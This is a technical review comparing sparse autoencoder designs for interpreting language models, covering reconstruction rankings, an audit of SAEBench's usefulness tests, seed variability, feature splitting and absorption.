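The law describes only TopK, so it can't be used to rank designs. But it gives a reason for caution about TopK's growing lead over ReLU, which the group measured at a single L0. If the benefit of width depends this much on k for TopK, it may also depend on L0 for ReLU, and the two slopes could be closer together at an L0 of 32 than at 128. The law also holds only while k is small compared with the number of entries in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

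### Seven designs under the same conditions

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench partly to replace such scattered tests with a single comparison. They trained over 200 SAEs with the same code, on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They compared ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing SAEs. P-annealing shifts the sparsity penalty during training from the sum of the latents' strengths toward a count of active latents. They trained each design with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640, but only the TopK variants can hit a target exactly, and the trained SAEs have L0 values from about 20 to 1,000.

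On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, the order by loss recovered was:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. p-annealing
7. ReLU

The Matryoshka SAEs in this panel use BatchTopK as their activation function, so the distance between first and fifth place is roughly the price of the nested loss. (Matryoshka did much better on several of SAEBench's other tests.)

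Between an L0 of 100 and 500, the gaps shrink until most designs perform about equally well, with only p-annealing and ReLU still clearly behind. This is partly because reconstruction gets easier for every design as L0 rises. An activation in Pythia-160M has only 768 entries, so a code with several hundred active latents barely compresses it. Scores are also close to the maximum, where small differences can matter a lot. Gao's group found that their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

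SAEBench also can't show how much the ranking would change with new random seeds. Its seven designs, three dictionary sizes, six L0 targets and two language models make 252 combinations, and it has a little over 200 SAEs, too few to cover each combination with several seeds.

### The same SAEs in 2026

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed scores for part of this panel. Its method replaces a trained SAE's activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, then trains the whole SAE a little longer at the same L0. Because the method was applied to SAEBench's ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, the paper reports scores for those originals too. The table gives the originals' squared errors on Gemma-2-2B for a target L0 of 80, with the L0 each SAE actually reached in brackets. The last column gives TopK's estimated error at JumpReLU's L0,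 interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the TopK SAEs at 80 and 160.

| Latents | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | TopK at JumpReLU's L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.547 (85) | 2.004 (84) | 2.067 (80) | 2.039 |
| 16,384 | 2.006 (111) | 1.634 (86) | 1.664 (80) | 1.628 |
| 65,536 | 1.664 (127) | 1.418 (86) | 1.416 (80) | 1.385 |

ReLU ranks last at every dictionary size even though it activates the most latents. In the widest dictionary, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 474 had an error of 1.120, about the same as the 1.142 of a TopK SAE with about a third as many active latents (an L0 of 160).

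The order of JumpReLU and TopK is much less clear. In the raw results, JumpReLU reconstructs better than TopK with 4,096 and 16,384 latents, and the two tie with 65,536. But JumpReLU also had four to six more active latents per token, a mismatch in L0 of about 7%. After adjusting for this difference, JumpReLU is still better with the smallest dictionary, but the two tie with the middle one and TopK is better with the largest.

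Dead latents may explain why JumpReLU falls behind as the dictionary grows. Yin and colleagues counted the latents that fired at least once on their evaluation text. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, almost all fired in both designs. In dictionaries of 65,536, 67% fired for JumpReLU and 90% for TopK, so the comparison was between about 44,000 working latents and 59,000. The gap was wider on Pythia-160M, where only 24% of the JumpReLU latents in the widest dictionary fired, against 80% for TopK. On that model, TopK had better reconstruction at all three dictionary sizes, with or without the adjustment for L0.

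The JumpReLU paper, however, reported few dead latents in dictionaries twice as wide, after training on 16 times as many tokens. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the paper used a different definition of a dead latent, one that fires on fewer than one token in ten million. Still, JumpReLU may well have ranked higher in SAEBench if it had been trained with its designers' recipe.

The ranking also depends on the fidelity measure. On Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and a target L0 of 160, JumpReLU had a slightly higher squared error than TopK, 1.34 against 1.30 (both multiplied by 100), but it raised the model's prediction loss by less, 0.116 against 0.125. Bussmann's group had seen the same pattern with JumpReLU and BatchTopK. On Gemma-2-2B, the evaluation code can't detect such small differences because it computes the loss in low-precision arithmetic, in steps of 1/64. One step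 corresponds to about 0.0016 of loss recovered, and the leading designs are often less than one step apart. In the widest dictionary at a target L0 of 80, for instance, JumpReLU and TopK both raised the loss by 0.094.

### Equal settings and equal chances

A shared training recipe like SAEBench's removes the suspicion that designers favored their own work, but its settings may suit some designs better than others.

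Gao and colleagues found, for example, that the highest learning rate at which training converges falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so it should be a quarter as high at 65,000 latents as at 4,000. Karvonen's group used the same learning rate for every dictionary size and design, so it can't have been equally close to the best value for all of them. A design that tolerates a poor learning rate would rank higher as a result, and might drop back after careful tuning.

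Training length raises a similar problem. According to Gao's group, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-2 grows roughly as dictionary width to the power 0.6, so a dictionary 16 times wider needs about five times as many. Every SAE in SAEBench was trained on 500 million tokens. The widest ones were probably the furthest from convergence, so their results depend on how quickly a design learns as well as how good it eventually becomes. Karvonen's group tracked TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents during training and found that many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens but were still rising slowly. They suggested that larger dictionaries might benefit from longer training.

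Compute per step also grows with dictionary size, so for the same number of steps, SAEBench's widest SAEs used about 16 times as much compute as its narrowest. Compute also differs between designs of the same width. Gating needs extra compute, so the gated SAE paper gave ReLU SAEs more latents to compensate, while SAEBench gave all designs the same number. Both choices are defensible, but the first shows which design makes the best use of a given amount of training compute, and the second shows which makes the best use of a dictionary of a given size.

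Gao and colleagues found that training a standard ReLU SAE with a low sparsity penalty and then keeping only its strongest latents is sometimes better than reaching the same L0 with a higher penalty. Most comparisons skip this step, so their ReLU frontiers understate what a trained ReLU SAE can do.

### Which parts of the order are firm

Despite that disadvantage, ReLU's last place seems reliable for SAEs as researchers normally train them. Three groups found ReLU behind TopK or gated SAEs, on language models ranging from a one-layer model to Gemma-7B, and the gap is often a factor of two or more in L0. Better tuning alone is unlikely to close it. Yin and colleagues tested this on a ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 122. When they trained it further with its activation function frozen, its error fell only from 2.60 to 2.54 (again multiplied by 100). When the activation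 function could also change, the error fell to 1.69, and the function developed a jump near zero much like JumpReLU's. Gao's group kept a ReLU SAE's decoder and choice of active latents but recomputed the latents' strengths to minimise the error, which also closed only part of the gap to TopK.

The order among the leading designs is less certain. JumpReLU is level with TopK or slightly ahead in its designers' tests but behind it in SAEBench, and in the 2026 scores the order depends on the dictionary size, the language model and the measure of fidelity. BatchTopK's lead over TopK has more support, since it appears in both Bussmann's tests and SAEBench. Those two sources aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an author of both, as well as of the gated and JumpReLU papers. Gated SAEs tied with TopK in one comparison and came behind both TopK and JumpReLU in SAEBench,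 so they probably rank just below the leaders.

The newest results also suggest that the gaps among the leading designs are close to the variation between training runs. Yin's group count their design as better than a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B because it lowered the error from 0.468 to 0.464, but the standard deviation across their three training runs was 0.007. Those runs all started from the same trained SAE, so SAEs trained from scratch would probably vary more.

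The uncertainty is mostly about which designs rank highest, which matters most to someone choosing one. Moving JumpReLU from third to first in SAEBench's list would change the recommended design, but Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings would still be 0.81.

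## The tests of usefulness and how reliable they are

Reconstruction scores don't settle the order of the leading designs, so a researcher choosing between TopK and JumpReLU might turn to tests closer to real uses of SAEs, such as the seven in SAEBench. This assumes that the tests can distinguish a better SAE from a worse one. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of five of the seven. Most could distinguish very different SAEs, but few could distinguish similar ones, and he recommends that researchers stop using two of them, SCR and TPP.

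### Tests that read the latents

For the automated interpretability score, Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents that aren't dead. GPT-4o mini reads passages in which a latent fires, with the activating tokens marked, and describes what the latent responds to. A judge, which is a fresh instance of the same model, then reads the description and 14 unmarked passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. Two of the passages contain the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample weighted toward strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions. A judge that always answered no would score 0.71, provided the latent doesn't fire in the random passages. The four widely used SAEs in Chanin's audit scored between 0.82 and 0.87, so the useful part of the scale is narrow.

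K-sparse probing measures how well k latents can identify a concept that people have already labelled, such as the profession of the person in a short biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. SAEBench has 35 of these yes-or-no tasks, from five datasets. The SAE encodes every token of a text, and the test averages each latent's strength over the text. It then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple linear classifier on those k averages, and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts. With k at 1, the score is high only if a single latent follows the concept closely. After publication, SAEBench added a second version of the test, sae-probes, which has 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

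Feature absorption has its own test because a low L0 makes it more likely. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But if the direction of the "short" latent also includes the first-letter information, the S latent can stay off, and the reconstruction is the same with one fewer active latent. Someone relying on the S latent would find that it works on most words that start with S but fails on a few for no apparent reason.

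To measure this, Karvonen's group first train a linear classifier on the raw activations for each letter. The S classifier gives a direction p, and the amount of p in an activation indicates how strongly the model represents the word as starting with S. The group use sparse probing to find the main S latents. (There may be several, because the SAE may have split the concept.) For each word that the classifier gets right, they calculate how much of p the main latents supply, M, and how much the other latents that point along p supply, A. If M falls short of the amount in the activation, the absorption score for that word is

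A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is 0. If an activation contains 10 units of p, of which the main latents supply 6 and others supply 3, the score is 3/9, or 0.33. With the published settings, a latent counts toward A however slightly it points along p, so accidental overlaps between directions may also raise the score. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

### Tests that change the latents

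The other four tests alter latents and measure the effect. In RAVEL, the aim might be to make the language model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy the values of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and let the model continue from it. They choose which latents to copy by training a selection mask on 7,000 examples. The Cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, the Isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. Karvonen's group use a method with more trainable parameters as a ceiling, and its disentanglement score is 0.87.

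The unlearning test measures how well an SAE can help remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The researchers discard latents that fire too often on Wikipedia articles, then keep the 10 or 20 that fire most often on biology texts. Whenever one of these latents fires, they replace its strength with a large negative number. They then test the model on questions it originally answered correctly. With a good SAE, it fails those about dangerous biology but still answers those about subjects such as history and geography. The researchers try 16 combinations of settings, discard those in which accuracy on the unrelated subjects is 0.99 or lower, and report the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Because the score is the best of up to 16 results, luck can improve it. Gemma-2-2B also knew enough to be tested on only one of the existing question sets.

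SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose it has to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is male and every nurse is female. It will learn to rely partly on gender. The researchers train a second classifier to detect gender, find the n latents that contribute most to it, and set those latents to zero. They then measure how accurately the first classifier identifies professions in balanced data:

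SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after the change, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, SCR is (0.75 − 0.65) / (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.4.

TPP doesn't need biased data. The researchers train one classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions, and find the n latents that contribute most to each. They zero the latents of one class at a time. The score is the average accuracy that the targeted classifier loses, minus the average that the others lose. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and that of the others by 0.02, the result for dentists is 0.18. (The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score.)

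Both results depend on n, the number of latents zeroed, so researchers write "SCR top-10" when they zero ten. Karvonen's group tried values from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, which a person could reasonably inspect. The relative performance of the designs was consistent from 5 to 50 but not at 500.

### Running the same test again

The 0.035 threshold comes from an experiment in which Chanin ran five tests and sae-probes five times each, with a new random seed every time. He used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope is Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs.

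If a test's scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin used the t-distribution, which allows for this. The smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is then

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
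| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

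TPP was the least reliable test relative to the size of its scores. The standard deviation of TPP top-50 was 23% of its mean, so two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the score itself for the difference to be reliable. For TPP top-20, the setting Karvonen's group prefer, the smallest reliable difference was about 0.063, which is larger than the mean score of 0.045.

The noise varies between SAEs, however. Chanin repeated the runs on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, one for GPT-2 and one for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviation of TPP top-50 was 0.025 on the smaller Gemma Scope SAE but only 0.003 on the Llama SAE. For SCR top-500, it ranged from 0.007 on the Llama SAE to 0.060 on the GPT-2 one. The thresholds in the table are therefore only a rough guide for other SAEs. By the same formula, averaging five runs for each SAE lowers the threshold from 3.9 standard deviations to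 about 1.5.

RAVEL's disentanglement score varies much less between runs than the two scores it averages, Cause and Isolation. Each of those had a standard deviation of almost 0.02, but their average had one of 0.001, which is possible only if one falls by nearly as much as the other rises. Each run's search for latents apparently ends with a different balance between changing the target attribute and protecting the others. This could easily give two SAEs different Cause scores.

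This noise is too small to explain the biggest gaps between designs. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka lead the others by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. For an SCR top-10 score of 0.174, a 30% lead would be 0.052, well above the threshold of 0.031.

### Tests that ignore the decoder

A test can give almost the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, so that each latent had another latent's direction. This ruins the reconstructions, but the sparse probing score only changed from 0.858 to 0.857, and the scores for sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed at 0.881 and 0.790.

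These three tests use only the encoder, so they check whether latents fire at the right times but not what the latents add to the reconstruction. SCR, TPP and RAVEL are more relevant to a researcher who wants to steer a model, because steering also needs the directions to be right. All three detected the damage, with SCR top-10 falling from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL disentanglement from 0.697 to 0.290.

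### Testing the tests on known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from features that they had chosen themselves. There are 16,384 features, and each is a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation adds up the directions d of the active features, multiplied by their strengths c, plus a constant b:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

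About 34 features are active at a time, and some fire much more often than others. To imitate the way concepts nest, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the root and three further levels, with four children per parent (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features). A feature can fire only when its parent does, and never together with a sibling. For example, "golden retriever" could fire only when "dog" did, and "dog" could not fire together with "bird". The standard SAE for this benchmark has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

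Since the features are known, two metrics can measure how well an SAE recovers them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that their directions match as closely as possible overall, then averages the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The F1 score measures how closely a latent's firing matches the presence of its feature. Precision, P, is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall, R, is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), so a latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72.

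Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best on both scores despite their poor reconstruction, except at low L0, where many of their latents died. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored nearly the same. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, much like the multi-step encoders that Zhu and colleagues suggested. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better and recovered the features worse. They concluded that it was exploiting accidental overlaps.

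For the audit, Chanin used 35 SAEs trained on these activations, covering five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP in which the concepts are known features or combinations of them. He left out automated interpretability, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model. The table shows Spearman's ρ between each test's ranking of the SAEs and their ranking by MCC. Like Kendall's τ, ρ is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

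| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for a single feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (n = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (n = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the dictionary (n = 10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores bunch together near the top. With k at 16, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

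Some of its correlation with MCC may also come from L0. In most designs, MCC rises slightly with L0 or levels off, so a test that gives higher scores at higher L0 would correlate with MCC even if it couldn't rank designs at the same L0. F1 falls at high L0 in most designs, and sparse probing with k at 16 had a ρ of −0.22 with F1 for single features. Chanin counts a test as valid if it correlates with either score, which is reasonable because the two scores measure different things, but a researcher who needs latents to fire at exactly the right times can't rely on a correlation with MCC.

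The last row of the table is a control, covering rare features that the SAEs were too small to learn, assuming each SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common ones. TPP scores on these features should not reflect an SAE's quality, but they tracked MCC better than TPP scores on features inside the dictionary did.

SCR top-10 has a respectable correlation of 0.65, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on it than a perfect dictionary that Chanin built, whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features. One plausible reason is that a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted feature in a single latent, so zeroing ten latents also removes nine others that the classifier may need. A worse dictionary spreads the feature over several latents, so more of the ten are worth removing. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as more latents are zeroed.

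Chanin repeated the comparison on three variants of the artificial data, in which features fired more often, less often or with more variable strength. SCR top-10's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. But each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so some of that range is probably due to chance.

### Scores during training

An SAE should become more useful as it trains, so its scores should rise. To check this, Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka. One SAE of each type had a k of 50 and the other had a k of 100. He ran every test at 27 points during training.

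Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement all improved. SCR and TPP top-500 got worse on all four SAEs. TPP rose for n of 10 or less and fell for n of 50 or more. SCR also fell at smaller values of n on the BatchTopK SAEs. At k = 50, SCR top-10 fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, about twice the smallest reliable difference from the reseeding experiment.

Chanin takes this as evidence against the tests, but some aspects of an SAE may also get worse with training. If latents became more specialised and absorption increased, for example, a falling SCR score could be correct. This explanation is less convincing for SCR top-500, which also ranked SAEs backwards on the artificial data. The evidence against SCR is more mixed at an n of 10 or 20, so Chanin's advice to avoid it altogether may be too strong. The case for TPP is weaker, because at small n it is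 very noisy and almost uncorrelated with MCC.

Chanin used the same four SAEs to measure how well each test distinguishes designs, dividing the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the amount each score varied from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than the variation between checkpoints. Squared error had a ratio of 14.2, sae-probes between 5.4 and 6.6, and default sparse probing 4.2 with k at 1. SCR had ratios between 3.5 and 3.9 when n was 20 or less, compared with 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for automated interpretability. The ratios for RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores were at or below 1, so choosing between these SAEs by their Cause scores at one checkpoint would be close to choosing at random.

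### Telling similar SAEs apart

SAE developers usually compare versions that differ in one detail, which is a harder problem. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in whether each training step drew one, two, three or four smaller dictionary sizes at random. He trained each variant from three random seeds, for 300 million tokens per run. He then divided the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes between checkpoints within a run.

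Variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Pure noise would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand tries. Three of the seven scores are closely related measures of reconstruction, and a fourth is the share of latents that are alive. The other three are tests of usefulness, namely sae-probes with k at 1 and at 5, and RAVEL disentanglement. Even for these three, about three quarters of the variation came from seeds and checkpoints.

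For default sparse probing with k = 1, the SAE variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the training seed for 71%. Rerunning the test on the same SAE wouldn't reduce the variation due to the seed. A researcher would have to train each variant with several seeds and average the results, which takes far more compute than repeating a test.

Nine of the scores, including SCR top-10 and default sparse probing with k = 1, had a different winner for each of the three seeds. This is only weak evidence against those scores, because Chanin calculates that three random choices among four variants would all differ 38% of the time. The more stable scores disagreed with each other. In all three seeds, the variant with one smaller size had the best reconstruction, while the variant with two smaller sizes had the best sae-probes score with k = 5.

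Chanin also measured how well the tests agree. On the four SAEs from the longer training runs, the average ρ between the rankings from two scores was 0.44. On the Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08, and default sparse probing at k = 1 had a ρ of −0.4 with the same test at k = 10. Four SAEs can be ranked in only 24 ways, so individual correlations are coarse. The first group also included SAEs with two different values of k, so some of its agreement may reflect L0 rather than design.

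These results show that the usual practice of training each variant once and running these tests once is not a reliable way to pick the best one. They don't prove that the tests miss real differences in usefulness, because the four Matryoshka variants may be about equally useful, in which case no good test would separate them.

Apart from the reseeding, the experiments on real activations all used Gemma-2-2B, and the longer runs had one training seed per SAE. The audit also leaves out absorption and unlearning. Chanin regards absorption as a diagnosis of one specific fault instead of a measure of overall quality, and says the unlearning test needs SAEs for chat models. Absorption is one of the two tests on which Karvonen's group found the largest gaps between designs, so an audit of it would be especially useful. (Chanin is himself an author of SAEBench and helped to build its absorption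 test.)

### How much the features depend on the seed

Training seeds affect scores so much partly because they change which features an SAE learns. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. They also found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do, according to *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026).

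*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares how consistent designs are across seeds, using artificial activations with about 6,000 known features. In one of its settings, the MCC between dictionaries from different seeds was 0.97 for ReLU, 0.93 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.58 for Matryoshka. ReLU was the most consistent even though its reconstructions were the worst, explaining 67% of the variance in the activations compared with 82% for TopK. Consistency is therefore another property that a reconstruction ranking can fail to predict.

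Matryoshka also recovered the true features worst in that setting, with an MCC of 0.67 against 0.86 for TopK, but it did best in SynthSAEBench. The kind of artificial data probably matters, because SynthSAEBench has trees of general and specific features, which suit a design that puts general latents first. A ranking on artificial data may hold only for language models whose features are organised in the same way, and nobody knows how a real language model's features are organised.

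The artificial figures are much higher than 30%, although they are average similarities and the 30% is a share of matching features. If real SAEs are as inconsistent as Paulo and Belrose found, a score for one SAE is weak evidence about another SAE of the same design. A latent that detects a concept well in one training run may have no equivalent in another.

### The token at which a latent is tested

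Another common way to judge a latent is to switch it off and measure how much the language model's predictions change. But a latent fires on many tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect on the token where it fires most strongly. Noël points out that this token depends on the SAE, so researchers may test the same latent on different text in two SAEs.

Noël matched latents with similar directions across six Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with different widths and sparsities. Any two SAEs agreed on the strongest token for only 30–48% of their matched latents. Among almost identical latents, the highest agreement was about 60%.

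Noël then trained six TopK SAEs from the same starting point, so a given latent began with the same direction in all six. Each SAE had one setting changed, such as the learning rate or k. Disagreement between SAEs about particular latents made up 7.6% of the variation in measured effects when each SAE was tested at its own strongest tokens, but was indistinguishable from zero at tokens common to all six. On a second model, Gemma-3-1B, testing at shared tokens reduced this figure from 11.9% to 2.4%. More text made the problem worse because there were more tokens to choose from. With 16 times as much text, the share of latents with the same strongest token in two SAEs fell from 18% to 10% on Gemma-2-2B.

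The measured effect also depends on the size of the change to the activation, which is larger when the latent being switched off fires strongly. In one comparison of rare latents, those in a trained dictionary had about 0.7 times the effect of those in a random one. After Noël divided each effect by the size of the change, the trained latents had about 1.7 times the effect of the random ones.

These results apply to experiments that switch off one latent and measure the size of the effect. They don't cover RAVEL, and Noël didn't test SCR or TPP, which zero many latents at once. For single latents, the remedy is to test every SAE at the same tokens, but this works only for latents that fire on a common token in all the SAEs. In Noël's experiments, 55% of the latents met this condition in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B, even though the SAEs shared a starting point. SAEs from different seeds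 would be harder to compare, since most of their latents may have no counterpart.

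## What changes when the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary generally improves an SAE's reconstructions, whatever its design. It also makes most designs worse at representing a general concept with a single latent, although the effect is much smaller for Matryoshka SAEs. Whether the designs keep the same order as the dictionary grows (the third premise) therefore depends on the metric used to rank them.

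### From 4,000 to a million latents

Karvonen and colleagues averaged each design's scores over its SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, separately for dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also scored Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which have up to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how the scores changed as the dictionaries grew.

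| Test | Designs other than Matryoshka, 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Matryoshka, 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Gemma Scope, 16,000 to 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse | Worse |
| SCR | Mostly worse | Mostly better | Worse |

ReLU remains the worst at reconstruction as the dictionary grows, and it falls further behind. In the squared errors that Yin and colleagues published for these SAEs, ReLU's error is about 25% higher than TopK's with 4,096 latents and about 35% higher with 65,536, when TopK's error is interpolated to ReLU's L0. Gao's group also found that TopK's lead over ReLU grows with the dictionary. The top of the ranking is less stable, since JumpReLU goes from slightly ahead of TopK to slightly behind it.

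Matryoshka's lead on absorption grows with dictionary size because its score hardly changes while the other designs' scores get worse. Karvonen and colleagues report similar trends in the smaller dictionaries, but the designs are easier to tell apart in the widest ones. A researcher who compared designs only at 4,000 latents would therefore underestimate the advantage of nesting.

Only the last row of the table depends on SCR, the test that Chanin's 2026 audit advised researchers to drop. If we ignore SCR, Matryoshka no longer appears to improve at separating concepts as it grows, but it still holds up better than the other designs. That comparison with other designs then rests on the absorption test, which the audit didn't cover.

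The SCR results are also not entirely consistent. The paper's text names Matryoshka as the only design that separates concepts better as the dictionary grows, but a caption in the appendix reports that ReLU's SCR score also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. ReLU had the lowest SCR scores of any design, so it had the most room to improve.

The SCR scores may be falling simply because the test zeroes a fixed number of latents. Twenty latents are 0.5% of a dictionary of 4,096 but only 0.03% of one with 65,536. To check this, the group compared the two larger sizes while zeroing anywhere from 5 to 500 latents. Designs without nesting still generally did worse in the larger dictionary, so the decline is not limited to one setting. But each comparison zeroed the same number of latents in both dictionaries. A stricter control would zero the same share of each, such as 20 latents in the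 smaller dictionary and 80 in the larger, which is four times the size. If the scores then matched, the larger dictionary would still separate the concepts, but a person would have more latents to inspect.

The seven-design comparison held the number of training steps fixed rather than compute. With equal compute, the widest SAEs would have seen about 31 million tokens instead of 500 million, and their advantage in reconstruction would have been smaller. How the amount of training affects absorption is less clear.

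The L0 of the ReLU SAEs also rose as their dictionaries grew. Since a higher L0 tends to reduce absorption, the averages may understate how much a wider dictionary harms the ReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues warn against using these averages to compare designs, because the designs have different spreads of L0.

In the Gemma Scope results, absorption keeps getting worse as dictionaries grow beyond the sizes at which the seven designs were compared. All these SAEs are JumpReLU, so the results can't show whether the order of the designs changes. It is also unknown whether Matryoshka's small increase in absorption would stay small at a million latents. For unlearning, the layer mattered more than the dictionary size. At the last layer tested in each language model, the scores were close to zero at every size.

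### Feature splitting

The likely cause of these mixed results is feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken's group. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text.

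Splitting can improve reconstruction without raising L0. A single latent for words that start with L adds the same direction for "lake" and "London", so other latents have to represent the capital letter. If that latent splits into one for lowercase and one for uppercase, each direction can include the case, and still only one fires on each word. Narrower latents may also be easier to describe, which would help explain why automated interpretability scores rise.

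Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this split in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best k latents for each letter, then added one more latent and counted it as part of a split if the classifier's F1 score rose by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent clearly raised the score for the letter L, but extra latents made little difference for the letter N. Splits were more common at low L0.

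The group don't regard this kind of splitting as a serious problem. Both L latents are easy to find, and together they replace the original. Depending on the task, a researcher might prefer them separate. But splitting lowers scores on tests that allow only a few latents per concept, and it can take a more harmful form.

### How absorption lowers the loss

Absorption is the more harmful form, in which the general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should. A small example shows why training favors it. Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions, s for "starts with S" and n for "snake". The activation is s on an ordinary S word and s + n on "snake", which also starts with S.

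The most readable SAE has one latent for each of the two features, whose directions are s and n. Both latents fire at strength 1 on "snake", so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. The "snake" latent can instead point along s + n, scaled to length 1. It then fires at √2 (about 1.41) and reconstructs "snake" on its own. L0 falls to 1 and the penalty to 1.41λ, while the reconstruction is exact in both cases.

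For this to work, the S latent must stay off on "snake" but fire on other S words. Its encoder can do this by measuring s − n. An ordinary S word then gives 1, and "snake" gives 1 − 1 = 0. The latent's decoder direction is still exactly s. A researcher who looked at the words that activate the latent most strongly would find only S words and have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

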